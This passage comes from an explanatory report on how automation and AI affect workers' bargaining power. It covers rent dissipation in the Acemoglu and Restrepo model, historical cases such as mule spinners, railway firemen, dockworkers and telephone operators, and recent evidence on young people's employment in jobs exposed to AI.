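| Employers use AI instead of people | Forecast, based on competition between firms; Restrepo's model allows people to keep working |
| Most income goes to the owners of compute | Derived by Restrepo, assuming that compute grows without limit |
| A few owners control most of the compute | Forecast by Drago and Laine, because AI is so expensive to build |
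| Governments neglect people whose work they don't need | Inferred mainly from oil-rich states |
| Voting and protest cannot prevent this | Forecast by Kulveit and colleagues, partly because AI could help governments suppress unrest |

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. Workers and voters who still have leverage could interrupt that progress or change who benefits from it. *Position* (2026), for example, proposes a tax on AI use and argues that governments must introduce it before they lose their incentive to look after their citizens.

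## Whether high pay protects a job or makes it a target

Even if all workers eventually lose their leverage to the owners of compute, some will lose it well before others. Groups that have won high pay could be among the last, because the union or professional body that raised their pay can also bargain over automation. But they could also be among the first, because a firm saves more by automating a highly paid worker's job than a low-paid one's.

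### Why firms automate well-paid work first

*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) adds rents to the task model. A rent is the part of a wage above what the worker could earn in their next best job. Rents can come from union contracts, licensing rules, norms about fair pay, or employers who pay extra to encourage effort. A factory worker on moderate pay may earn a large rent, while a highly paid surgeon earns none if another hospital would pay just as much.

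Suppose a factory worker earns 27 an hour and could earn 20 elsewhere, so the rent is 7. A machine can do the same work for 24 an hour. If the firm buys the machine, it saves 3 an hour, while the worker moves to the other job and loses 7. Together they are 4 worse off, because the economy now spends 24 on a machine to free labour that is worth only 20 elsewhere. The firm automates anyway because it compares the machine's cost with the wage it pays, not with what the worker could earn elsewhere.

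A rival factory that pays 20 for the same work would wait until the machine cost less than 20. If the machine's cost falls by 10% a year, the better-paid job becomes worth automating almost three years before the other. If the cost halves every year, the gap is only about five months. High pay therefore affects the timing less when machines get cheaper quickly.

The better-paid worker earns the rent for as long as the job lasts, then earns the same 20 that workers at the rival factory earned all along. So a rent can shorten a job without leaving the worker worse off than someone who never earned a rent, apart from any time spent looking for work.

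Acemoglu and Restrepo (2023), in slides on an earlier version of the research, give an example from 19th-century canneries. Skilled tinsmiths sealed the cans and had a lot of bargaining power, which led James Cox to develop a machine for the job. Non-union workers could run it, and it replaced some of the tinsmiths even though it was less productive than they were.

For a whole group of workers, rents add a term to the wage formula from the first section:

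(1/λ) × (growth in output − share of tasks lost) − ρ × share of tasks lost

Here ρ measures how much larger rents were in the automated jobs than in the group's average job. In the first section's example, a group lost 10% of its tasks while output grew by 3%, and its wage fell by about 14%. If ρ is 0.35, the wage falls by another 3.5 percentage points. In the full model, displaced workers also compete for other groups' tasks, which spreads part of the 14% loss to those groups. But the group whose jobs were automated bears the entire loss of rents.

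### Evidence from the United States

To test the model, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared the wages of 500 groups of US workers in 1980 with their wages around 2016. They estimated how much robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery had reduced labour's share of income in each of 49 industries. They then divided the effect among the groups according to who did routine work in those industries.

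A group's average wage fell by about 19% relative to other groups for each additional 10 percentage points of its tasks that it lost. *Tasks at work* used similar data but estimated a 12% fall, so the exact size of the effect depends on the method.

Within each group, automation generally reduced wages more for higher-paid workers. For every 10 percentage points of a group's tasks lost to automation, wages fell by about 16% in the lower part of its wage distribution and by 25% to 30% in much of the upper part. The largest losses were between the 70th and 95th percentiles, where the model predicts that workers have rents to lose. If automation had only made the group's skills less valuable, everyone's wage should have fallen by about the same percentage.

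At the 99th percentile, however, wages fell by only about as much as at the bottom, probably because machines could not do some of the best-paid tasks. High pay attracts automation only once a machine can do the work, so this evidence is consistent with the view that workers keep bargaining power in tasks AI cannot yet do.

Rents are hard to observe because a high wage may also reflect ability or unpleasant working conditions. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore estimated rents in several ways.

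| Sign that the automated jobs paid rents | Estimated rent |
|---|---|
| Wages fell further in the upper part of a group than in the lower part | 37% |
| The industry and occupation paid similar workers more than others did in 1980 | 39% |
| Workers who lost such jobs earned less in their next one | 20% |
| Workers seldom left for another job | 28% |
| Workers seldom quit into unemployment | 45% |

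The third estimate compares the same people before and after they lost a job, so differences in ability cannot explain it. Adjusting for working conditions with data from a 1977 survey reduced the first three estimates to 28%, 37% and 19%. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the lost jobs paid about 35% more than these workers' alternatives. The loss of this extra pay, or rent, explains about one-fifth of the relative fall in wages among exposed groups.

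Industries that paid higher rents also automated more, which supports the idea that firms target those rents. There is weaker evidence that workers lost more rents early in the period, as they would if firms automated the highest-rent jobs first.

The effect on productivity is less certain. In the main estimate, automation cut costs enough to raise US productivity by about 3% over the whole period, but moving workers out of high-rent jobs cancelled 90% of that gain. If rents were 20% instead of 35%, this shift would have cancelled about 60% of the gain. If they were 50%, as the 2023 slides estimated, automation would have slightly reduced productivity. These figures all assume that every kind of automation cut the cost of a task by 30%, a number that comes from industrial robots.

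### A pay cut instead of a machine

In the factory example, any wage between 20 and 24 an hour would leave both the firm and the worker better off than if the machine did the job. At 22, the firm would save 5 instead of 3, and the worker would earn 2 more than elsewhere. Under what economists call efficient bargaining, the two sides negotiate over jobs as well as pay and leave no such gain unused. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that their result wouldn't hold in that case, because it depends on their assumption that rents do not adjust fully.

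Byambasuren (2025) notes in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* that bargaining over employment is rare. In Germany, for example, unions and employers usually negotiate pay for a whole industry in a region, and each firm then decides how many people to employ. Hyundai's promise to hire 500 workers is closer to efficient bargaining, though it covered few jobs.

Efficient bargaining would save the worker's job but still weaken their bargaining power. At 22 an hour, the worker has lost 5 of the original 7 in rent, even though the firm never bought the machine. If the machine's cost then fell to 18, no wage would suit both sides and the worker would lose the job too. The rent therefore shrinks whether or not pay can adjust.

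This is the threat effect from the first section. Arnoud found it in US survey data, and also found that experience in an occupation raised pay less when the threat of automation was greater. Workers who had spent years getting good at a job could therefore lose part of the reward for that experience while still doing the job.

The size of the threat effect is harder to establish. The San Francisco Fed's estimate that automation caused about half the fall in the US labour share comes from a model fitted to quarterly data on unemployment, vacancies, wages and productivity. The estimate includes the effects of machines that firms adopted, so it does not measure the threat alone.

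Byambasuren tested whether the threat of automation increased employers' power over workers in German manufacturing between 1998 and 2018. The study measured that power by the gap between the extra revenue a worker brought in and the worker's pay. The average worker received 79 cents of each extra euro they brought in. Byambasuren estimated each district's exposure to industrial robots, using robot adoption in six other European countries to separate the effect of the technology from local economic conditions. Across all workers, the effect on employers' power was close to zero, but robots did increase employers' power over routine workers in East Germany, where unions are weaker.

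Arnoud, by contrast, found a larger effect where unions were stronger. Similarly, a study summarised in National Affairs' *Real work* found that robots weakened the link between unemployment and inflation in US cities, particularly in highly unionised ones. That would make sense if the threat of automation held back raises when jobs were plentiful. Strong unions may have more pay to lose, but they are also better able to resist, and the evidence doesn't settle which matters more.

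### When a threat raises pay

In *Obsolescence Rents*, Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues (2024) found that pay in a threatened occupation can rise. They studied American teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons. By about 1910 it was clear that motor trucks were coming, but trucks did not replace many teamsters until after the First World War. In between, teamsters' wages rose while their number fell, and then both dropped sharply.

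Young people avoided the occupation because it might not last. Suppose a young worker could earn 20 an hour elsewhere and expects to spend two decades as a teamster. If there is an even chance that a teamster's pay will fall to 12 in the second decade, the job has to pay about 22.7 now to match the alternative. An older worker who plans to retire within ten years needs only 20, so the higher wage is a good reason to join. Older people became more likely to start work as teamsters and less likely to leave.

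Cavounidis and colleagues found a similar pattern in modern US occupations. Occupations that a 2013 forecast rated more likely to disappear because of computers had slower job growth, faster wage growth and a faster-aging workforce. Truck drivers are also getting older, which suggests that young people are wary of a job that self-driving trucks could eliminate.

These results are hard to reconcile with Arnoud's, because both studies rated US occupations by how easily machines could take them over. Timing may explain the difference. In 1910, when trucks were still impractical, a firm could not use them as a threat in wage talks, but a teenager choosing a career could already take them into account. The threat of automation would then raise pay while the machine is years away and lower it once the firm could buy one. Rising pay is therefore a poor sign that leverage will last, as it is with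 the last task in a job.

### Who benefits from a strong union

Unions have protected the pay of workers whose jobs machines could do. *Automation and occupational wage trends* finds that collective bargaining did more for wages in routine occupations than in others. If US union coverage had stayed at its 1984 level, pay in the most routine occupations might have kept up with pay in low-wage occupations until 2015, instead of falling behind. But routine occupations' share of employment shrank, so such gains may increasingly have led to job losses.

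The people who lose those jobs are often not the ones who won the raise. Huetsch (2024) argues that unions make layoffs costly, so firms reduce their workforce by hiring fewer people, and may start before they adopt the technology. Older workers keep their jobs, and automation hurts younger ones more. Successful bargaining can therefore help current members keep their jobs and leverage longer, even as the occupation shrinks.

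Workers' bargaining power can also lead firms to buy different machines. Workers have leverage over an employer that has paid for specialised equipment, because the equipment is worth little without people to run it. The economist Presidente argues that when workers can use this leverage to claim part of the return on the equipment, firms have a strong incentive to invest in robots.

### Rents and scarcity pay

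Some workers earn more because few people have their skills and several employers want them, so not all high pay is a rent. Suppose the factory worker earns 27 because another firm would also pay 27. The first firm still buys the machine for 24, but the machine now frees labour worth 27, so the economy gains 3. The worker moves to the other firm and loses nothing, unless that firm can use the machine too.

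Scarcity pay therefore gives a firm as much reason to automate as a rent does, because the firm pays the same wage in either case. But a worker with another offer at 27 can credibly threaten to quit, while one whose pay would drop to 20 cannot and depends on a union or a legal rule to keep the rent.

Going by the signs that Acemoglu and Restrepo use, workers probably earn rents if similar work pays less elsewhere, if they would earn less after losing the job, and if they seldom quit. The table uses these signs to help sort the groups from earlier sections, but its answers are judgements rather than measurements.

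| Group | Main source of high pay | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung memory-chip workers | Mostly rent | Foundry workers at the same company do similarly specialised work for about a third of the bonus |
| East and Gulf Coast dockworkers | Mostly rent | They won their last large raise by striking, and few other jobs open to them would pay as much |
| Licensed professionals | Both | Their skills take years to learn, and licensing also keeps competitors out |
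| Screenwriters | Both | A union contract sets minimum pay, but studios compete for the most sought-after writers |
| Bookkeepers | Mostly scarcity | Computers took over the simpler tasks, and fewer people can do the rest |
| Non-union truck drivers | Scarcity, where pay is high | Almost anyone with a licence can enter, but young people are reluctant to |

Whether workers receive a rent through wages or a bonus pool also affects how much a firm gains by automating their jobs. A firm that cuts a dockworker's job saves the whole wage, including the rent, but Samsung would still owe its full bonus pool after cutting a chip worker's job. The dockworkers therefore depend more on their contract's limits on machines.

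### Whether AI will follow the same pattern

The US data end in 2016, before generative AI, and Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that machines took over only routine tasks. AI can also do non-routine work such as writing and analysis, so it may affect different people. But the earlier losses extended beyond factory workers. Exposed graduates lost rents at a similar rate to exposed workers without degrees, although fewer of their tasks were automated.

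How people use AI also matters. Chanoi and Bangert Drowns (2025) use Anthropic's distinction between automation and augmentation in their study of AI exposure and wages, *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*. Automation means that a person hands a whole task to AI, while augmentation means that the two work together, for example when AI checks or helps refine the person's work. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, workers lose rents when machines take over their tasks, but better tools for tasks that people still do don't directly reduce those rents.

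AI may also save far more than the 30% that Acemoglu and Restrepo assume. Larger savings would make an overall economic gain more likely, even if workers lose their rents, and would make high pay matter less in deciding whose job goes first. If AI could do the factory worker's job for 2 an hour, the firm paying 27 and the rival paying 20 would both want to switch immediately. The better-paid workers would keep their jobs longer only if they had also won some control over the machines.

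## How long earlier groups held on after machines could do their work

Some earlier groups won control over new machines, and a few of them kept their leverage for decades after a machine could do their work. Others lost it before the machine arrived. The table compares six occupations in Britain and the United States. A machine counts as workable once firms used it commercially, often long after its invention. The dates in the third column are judgements because leverage usually faded over several years. Many people kept their jobs long after their leverage was gone.

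| Group | Workable machine | Lost the power to set terms | What delayed the loss | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English handloom weavers | About 1830 for coarse and medium cloth, 1850s–1880s for fine cloth | Before 1820 | Very little, because anyone could enter the trade | The weavers, through falling pay |
| Lancashire mule spinners | About 1830 (self-acting mule), early 1880s (ring frame) | 1920s | They ran the self-acting mule and controlled promotion | Assistants waiting for promotion |
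| US telephone operators | 1919 at AT&T | Early 1920s | Nothing they controlled | Operators in post, especially those over 25 |
| Pacific coast dockworkers | Late 1950s | Gave up many work rules in 1960, but still have leverage | Costly strikes, control of entry and exclusive rights to dock work | Men without full registration, and would-be entrants |
| US locomotive firemen | 1925–1934 (diesel engines) | 1963 | A 1937 contract and the threat of a national strike | Railways at first, then junior firemen and entrants |
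| New York newspaper typesetters | 1960s (computers) | 1974 | Strikes and contract limits | Newspapers at first, then entrants |

### Weavers and telephone operators

In the early 19th century, handloom weavers made almost all of Britain's cotton cloth. *Were British Cotton Entrepreneurs Technologically Backward?* (Ciliberto, 2010) dates the perfected power loom to about 1830, and only for coarse and medium cloth. But weavers' pay had already more than halved between about 1800 and 1820, when Britain had only around 14,000 power looms and more than 200,000 handloom weavers. Plain weaving was easy to learn, and people kept joining the trade. Parliament refused the weavers' request for a minimum wage in 1808. Many weavers worked at home, spread across thousands of households, so they found it hard to organise a strike that would hurt the merchants who employed them.

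Hand weavers had already lost their bargaining power before the power loom took work from them. Tens of thousands were still weaving by hand in the 1840s, at wages low enough to compete with the machine.

American telephone operators also kept their jobs for reasons that had little to do with leverage. Mechanical switching, which let callers dial their own calls, dates from 1889. AT&T, which dominated the US telephone business, first used it in 1919 and didn't replace its last local operators until 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute the delay partly to how much of the business depended on operators, who also timed calls for billing and helped callers who couldn't get through. To replace them, AT&T needed new telephones, directories, equipment and prices. Callers were used to asking for an exchange by name, so the company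 had to put letters on the dial. Mechanical switching also paid for itself mainly in large cities, where manual switching had become slow and expensive.

In April 1919 telephone operators in New England went on strike, stopped most of the region's telephone service for several days and won a raise. But up to 40% of operators quit each year, which probably made it hard to sustain a union, and by the early 1920s company unions had replaced the independent ones. So most operators had lost their independent union before their city got dial telephones.

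Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used AT&T records and local newspapers to find out when each city switched to dial. Their main sample was 2,846 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, and 261 of them had switched by 1940. A small city usually switched all at once, so most of its telephone operators' jobs disappeared together.

The operators were difficult to follow from one census to the next because most women changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to trace about 27,000 operators over a decade. They compared these women with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods, and with operators in cities that had not switched.

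After a switch, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80%. Women who had been operators beforehand were 8 percentage points, or about a third, less likely to be operators ten years later. Those over 25 suffered most and were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job. Former operators who still worked were in occupations that paid about 5% less than those of their counterparts in other cities.

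Younger women who had not yet started work fared better than career operators, who had to start again in another occupation. The younger women's employment rate did not fall, because more of them became typists, secretaries or waitresses. Some of these jobs paid less than telephone work, but Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign of a general fall in young women's wages, although wage data from the period are limited.

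### The spinners who ran the machine

Lancashire's mule spinners did much better. The mule drew out cotton and twisted it into yarn, and working it took strength and skill. After strikes in the 1820s, manufacturers who hoped to replace the spinners with cheaper workers asked the engineer Richard Roberts to build a mule that would do the skilled part by itself. Roberts's self-acting mule worked well by about 1830 and spread over the following decades.

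The spinners stayed on as minders, who each ran a pair of self-acting mules and paid their own assistants, called piecers, to join broken threads. *Production Relations, Labor Productivity, and Choice of Technique* (1981) notes that employers and piecers both tried and failed to undermine this system. Its wage figures imply that a minder in the town of Oldham earned just over twice as much per hour as a senior piecer in the 1890s. Senior piecers had usually spent years beside the same machines, so much of that gap was probably a rent from controlling promotion. Each minder usually had two piecers, so many piecers never became minders.

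Employers also benefited from the arrangement. Minders supervised the piecers, so mills did not have to pay overseers to do it, and agreed lists of wage rates helped prevent price wars between mills.

The ring frame, which became practical in the early 1880s, was a greater threat because mills could hire semi-skilled women to run it. Yet it spread slowly in Britain. Lazonick (1983), in *Industrial Organization and Technological Change*, reports that rings made up 87% of cotton spindles in the United States in 1913 but only 19% in Britain. As late as 1954, 59% of British spindles were still on mules. Historians disagree about whether the spinners' union did much to slow the change.

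Lazonick mainly blames the structure of the industry. Most British firms either spun yarn or wove cloth, so yarn had to be shipped between firms. Ring frames wound it onto heavy wooden bobbins, which were expensive to ship and had to be returned. A firm that did both on one site would have avoided this expense.

Ciliberto tested this explanation with trade directories covering thousands of Lancashire firms between 1885 and 1910. Firms that only spun were the first to adopt rings, and hardly any firm changed its structure when adopting them. Specialisation may have raised the cost of using rings, but it didn't prevent firms from buying them.

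The case that the union delayed the switch from mules to rings is also weak. Procter and Toms (2000), in *Growth, Profits and Technological Choice*, argue that employers were doing too well with mules to need rings. The Brooklands Agreement, which ended a lockout in 1893, allowed wages to change only once a year and by at most 5%. Between 1896 and 1914 cotton firms' profits rose, while their workers' real wages grew more slowly than those of other workers. Early users of rings in Rochdale said they wanted cheaper machinery, lower maintenance and savings on cotton, but did not mention savings on labour.

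These wage figures cover cotton workers in general, so the minders may have done better than average. But a union that could not win its members a larger share of rising profits probably could not have kept out a much more profitable machine. The mule also remained competitive for finer yarns, because spinning them on rings required longer, more expensive cotton.

The minders' control of the work explains how they kept their pay when the self-acting mule arrived. The slow spread of ring spinning protected their jobs for longer, but it isn't good evidence of their leverage. That leverage declined when British cotton exports collapsed after the First World War, because a strike did little harm to a mill owner who could not sell the yarn. The number of mule spindles fell from 43.8 million in 1927 to 28 million in 1937, and to 1.6 million by 1963.

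### The firemen's contract

Firemen kept the boilers going on steam locomotives. Diesel locomotives had no fire to tend, and American railways began using them in freight yards in 1925 and on passenger trains in 1934. In 1937, the firemen's union won a national agreement that required a fireman on every diesel passenger train and on most diesel freight and yard locomotives. The railways conceded little at the time because very few diesels were in service. By 1959 they had replaced steam with diesel, and the rule covered tens of thousands of jobs.

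Emergency Board No. 177 (1970), a panel President Nixon appointed later in the dispute, lists the railways' attempts to escape the rule. In 1956 the railways demanded its removal but dropped the demand in return for a three-year pause in wage claims. In effect, the union gave up a chance of higher pay to keep the jobs.

The railways tried again in 1959. The union could threaten to stop trains across the country, which gave it great leverage but also brought in the government. After years of inquiries and failed mediation, Congress imposed arbitration in August 1963, which Time magazine described as a first in peacetime. The arbitrators found that almost all of the 33,000 firemen on freight and yard trains were unnecessary. They rejected the common accusation that firemen did nothing useful, but on freight trains a brakeman usually rode in the cab too and could do the fireman's remaining work.

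The ruling let the union keep firemen on only 10% of the crews in question. Railways eliminated 18,000 jobs and saved more than $1 billion in six years. The union spent those years trying to get the jobs back and struck three railways in July 1970. Emergency Board No. 177 recommended that the remaining firemen, about 20,000, keep their jobs but that no one hired later become a fireman. By 1985 about 5,000 of the jobs were left, and another presidential panel recommended ending those by attrition too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*.

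Firemen kept some jobs for nearly half a century after the 1937 agreement, but their union lost control over staffing in 1963. Railways paid for the unneeded jobs until then. After that, firemen with little seniority lost the most. The Harvard Crimson's *The Railroads* (1963) reports that an earlier commission had proposed letting most firemen's jobs end through attrition, but dismissing the most junior firemen with benefits.

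Newcomers lost a career path as well as a job, because firemen had traditionally gone on to become engineers, who drive the trains. By 1970 the union was presenting figures on a shortage of engineers, which it blamed on the job cuts.

### Deals on the docks and in newspapers

Pacific coast dockworkers sold their restrictive work rules while they could still enforce them. The rules limited the size of loads, set the number of men in each gang and often required men to handle the same cargo more than once. By the late 1950s, forklifts, pre-packed loads and the first shipping containers had made these rules much more expensive for employers. In October 1960, employers and the dockworkers' union, the ILWU, signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement. The agreement, available on the website of the union's Local 19 branch, allowed employers to use labour-saving machinery and did not require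 them to hire unnecessary men.

In return, employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. The fund paid for pensions and other benefits. It also guaranteed a minimum weekly pay if the changes reduced the men's hours, but not if a decline in trade reduced them.

FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a local history, estimates that the agreement saved the industry about $200 million by 1966. By that estimate, the fund received about 15 cents for every dollar saved. The dockworkers also got raises and more secure jobs, so their total share was larger.

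The agreement covered only dockworkers who were already fully registered, so the number with guarantees would shrink as they left. Partially registered men, who got work only after the fully registered, had no claim on the fund. The deal also made unauthorised strikes more expensive for the union, since employers could withhold up to $13,650, a full day's contribution for the whole coast, for each day of a stoppage.

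But the dockworkers kept the exclusive right to handle cargo on the dock, although employers could decide whether it needed handling there. The union continued to admit new members, and in 1971 it struck for more than 100 days, partly over who would pack containers. In 1979 Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, called the setback to dockworkers "only temporary", as Air Freight News recounts. Full-time registered workers earned an average of $243,000 in 2024, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Contract Highlights*. The association represents employers and has a reason to publicise high pay, but few groups of manual workers earn close to that much.

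New York's newspaper typesetters made a similar trade in 1974, but it ended differently. In the late 19th century, their union had made sure that trained printers operated the Linotype, which cast a whole line of metal type at once. Computers were harder for the union to control, because reporters and advertising staff could type text straight into them.

Newspapers are vulnerable to strikes because they can't sell yesterday's edition. In 1962–63, a typesetters' strike shut down New York's main papers for 114 days, but it hurt employers that were already in trouble. By 1967, four of the city's seven main daily papers had disappeared, for several reasons, and the typesetters had fewer places to work.

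In 1974 the typesetters' union agreed that *The New York Times* and the *Daily News* could automate as they wished. The eleven-year contract guaranteed about 1,800 typesetters work for the rest of their careers, but the papers no longer had a reason to train anyone to replace them. *The Times* printed its last edition from metal type in 1978.

A group that admits nobody new loses leverage even if no member loses a job. Suppose a group of 1,800 typesetters shrinks by 5% each year. About 1,080 remain after ten years and 645 after twenty, and by then most of the newspaper's staff can do their work. The typesetters could enforce their guarantee in court, but refusing to work would have put little pressure on the newspaper to offer better terms.

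### What the lasting groups had in common

Groups seem to have kept their bargaining power much longer when they ran the new machine themselves. Two of the six groups each faced two machines, which allows a comparison within the same occupation. Spinners operated the self-acting mule and kept their position for about 90 years, but they had no comparable role at the ring frame, and their trade died out as rings replaced mules. Typesetters operated the Linotype and kept their leverage for roughly 80 years, but they gave up control within about a decade once other staff could type into a computer. The later machines were also better, which may explain part of the difference.

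The firemen's case shows that a contract can preserve workers' bargaining power, at least for a while, after they are no longer needed to run the machine. The firemen won their contract before the railways had much reason to resist it. A similar rule would have been far harder to win in 1955, when diesels were common and the railways had to pay a wage for each unneeded fireman.

The groups that lasted also had more control over who could join them than those that did not. Weavers and telephone operators could not keep other people out, and both lost their leverage early. Minders, dockworkers and typesetters had a say in who could join them. Firemen had less control over hiring, but seniority rules protected those already employed. Controlling entry helps only while the work stays within the occupation, and people could write news stories on computers without joining the typesetters' union.

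The evidence on strikes is more mixed. Every group that lasted could stop something expensive, but so could the telephone operators in 1919. The firemen's strike threat was so large that Congress took the decision away from them. Strikes may also have encouraged automation. Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities where operators had unionised by 1920 were about 9 percentage points more likely to get dial service by 1940. The average across all cities was 13%. The link is weak in some versions of their analysis, and city size mattered far more.

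Workers got buyouts because they had leverage, and nobody offered one to the weavers or the operators. Employers agreed to buyouts because they expected to save more than they paid. The deals for firemen and typesetters protected existing workers and closed the trade to new ones. The dockworkers' deal also favoured existing workers, but the trade stayed open to new ones and the union kept its claim on the remaining work. That is probably why the dockworkers still had leverage sixty years later.

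When a trade closes to new workers, the harm to them depends on what other work they can find. Young women in cities with dial telephones found other jobs, so losing access to telephone work did many of them little harm. The incumbent operators, who had no buyout, bore most of the loss. A guarantee for incumbents can therefore be fair to both generations when similar jobs are plentiful, but it is much less fair when those jobs are scarce.

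### Reasons for caution about AI

Six cases are too few to show which of these advantages mattered most, especially as the strongest groups had several of them. The sample is also skewed towards powerful unions, which left contracts, strike records and government inquiries, so historians know much more about them than about groups that lost quickly. Including the weavers and operators only partly corrects for this. Most occupations that machines replaced probably held on for less time than the spinners or the firemen.

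Displaced workers in the past could also turn to other work that only people could do. This preserved their outside option and explains why later generations did better than those already in the job. Feigenbaum and Gross find that job losses outweighed new opportunities where demand for young women's work was weaker, such as in manufacturing cities and cities hit by the Depression. If AI took over secretarial work at the same time as telephone work, the next generation would have fewer other jobs to turn to.

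The earlier machines improved slowly, too. The power loom took at least two more decades to spread from coarse cloth to fine, and AT&T needed 59 years to replace its local operators everywhere. Attrition works well at that speed. If 5% of a workforce leaves each year, half of it has gone after about 14 years, but only 14% after three years. If machines could do the whole job within three years, an employer would have to either dismiss most of its staff or pay them for work it no longer needed. Savings from AI might be large enough to pay for a guarantee against dismissal, but workers would have very little time to negotiate one.

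Earlier machines also left people with tasks that further improvements did not threaten. A better diesel engine still could not couple wagons, and a faster spinning mule still needed someone to join broken threads. The minders kept their leverage because the mule had to be supervised and union members held that job. A right to supervise AI that a group wins today could lose its value if AI becomes able to supervise itself.

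## Whether office workers or manual workers lose leverage first

Most earlier machines took over manual work, but AI began with computer work, so a common forecast is that office workers will lose leverage first, while electricians, builders and carers keep theirs for years longer. The evidence so far fits this forecast for young people trying to start office careers, but less well for experienced office staff, whose employment and pay have held up. How long manual workers keep their advantage depends on how soon robots can do their work and how many displaced office workers try to join them.

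### Computer work and physical work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on 240 projects of the kind freelancers do online, such as product design, architecture and data analysis. Professionals had already completed each project, taking a median of 11.5 hours and charging a median of $200. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. The best AI passed on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reports 16.1% by July 2026, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

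A higher AI success rate gives clients a better alternative to hiring a freelancer. Suppose an AI attempt costs $30, including the client's time to check the result, and AI is equally likely to succeed at every project. At a 2.5% success rate, trying AI first saves money on average only when a freelancer would charge more than $1,200. At 41.3%, it does so when a freelancer would charge more than about $73. Freelancers still get the projects that AI fails, but more of them compete for each one.

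However, the index covers only part of office work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve dealing with people and projects whose results take time to appear. Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such tests are well-defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job. An employee also has to find out what the client wants and deal with the consequences if the work is wrong.

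Progress in automating physical work is less even. Robots already do paid work where the surroundings are controlled or well mapped. Amazon said in July 2025 that it had deployed a million robots in its warehouses, and that spring Waymo's driverless taxis were giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week. Humanoid robots are further behind, and Hyundai doesn't plan to use its Atlas robot in a factory until 2028. An electrician who rewires old houses is probably safer from automation than a warehouse worker or a taxi driver, because what's behind the walls varies.

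Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, bases a similar ranking on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with things people find easy, such as handling objects, and do well at things people find hard, such as mathematics. Schaal had a language model score about 19,000 job tasks on four properties:

- how much people differ in their ability to do the task
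- how much digital training data exists for it
- how much it depends on know-how that people can't easily write down
- how much better suited the brain is to it than a neural network

Management, science and engineering scored as the most automatable, and maintenance, farming and construction as the least. The scores rank tasks by how hard they are to automate and don't predict when that will happen. One obstacle, the shortage of training data for robots, could ease quickly once thousands of robots are recording their own work.

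Even a capable robot would take time to spread, because a factory has to build each one, whereas a firm can copy software immediately. If the world's manufacturers made 10,000 suitable robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would take ten years to make 10 million. This delay gives manual workers leverage that translators lack, because a manager can't credibly threaten to replace a plumber with a robot that won't arrive for five years.

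Manual workers lost wages and jobs where robots arrived in the past. Schaal cites a 2020 study by Acemoglu and Restrepo, which found that one more industrial robot per thousand workers in the United States lowered local wages by 0.42% and the share of people with a job by 0.2 percentage points.

### Young people and the missing jobs

The most detailed recent evidence on office work comes from data held by ADP, an American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment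 in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. A year earlier, this gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer young people. Young workers already in exposed jobs left or lost them less often than before. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it as an assistant.

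Base pay hardly changed, which is surprising if employers now have more bargaining power. In the simple bargaining formula, a better machine lowers the wage before anyone loses a job, but here employment fell first. Firms may find it easier to stop recruiting than to offer lower salaries. Among people of all ages who stayed with the same employer, base pay did grow slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. That could be an early effect of the threat of automation, but the difference is small, and the records leave out bonuses and shares, which make up much of the pay in some office jobs.

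Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline, and some of their own results suggest caution:

- Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic. Young workers' employment in the most exposed group has fallen by about 30 percentage points relative to the least exposed since mid-2020, but 13 of those points only reversed the boom.
- The gap between these two groups since November 2022 is 18 percentage points. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halves it to 9.
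- From 2022 to 2024, the same gap was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in a national survey, too small to distinguish from zero.

Higher interest rates, a popular alternative explanation, made almost no difference to the result. The evidence that young people have fallen behind in jobs exposed to AI is therefore fairly strong, but the size of the gap and AI's part in it are uncertain.

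The best evidence that AI chatbots have had little effect on workers comes from Denmark, where firms can hire and dismiss people about as easily as in the United States. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with similar ones that had not, before and after ChatGPT's release. The effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the data rule out an average effect of more than 2%. Early-career employment had fallen in exposed Danish occupations too, but no more in workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than in others.

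This result counts strongly against blaming AI for the early part of the American decline. But the Danish records end in December 2024, ten months before the best AI scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The comparison also can't detect effects that are the same for adopters and non-adopters. For example, a firm without chatbots might postpone hiring juniors because it expects to need fewer of them soon. In an American study that Schaal cites, firms that adopted AI cut their early-career hiring by 22% from 2023. That study identified adopters from job adverts, and Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that adverts reliably show which firms use AI.

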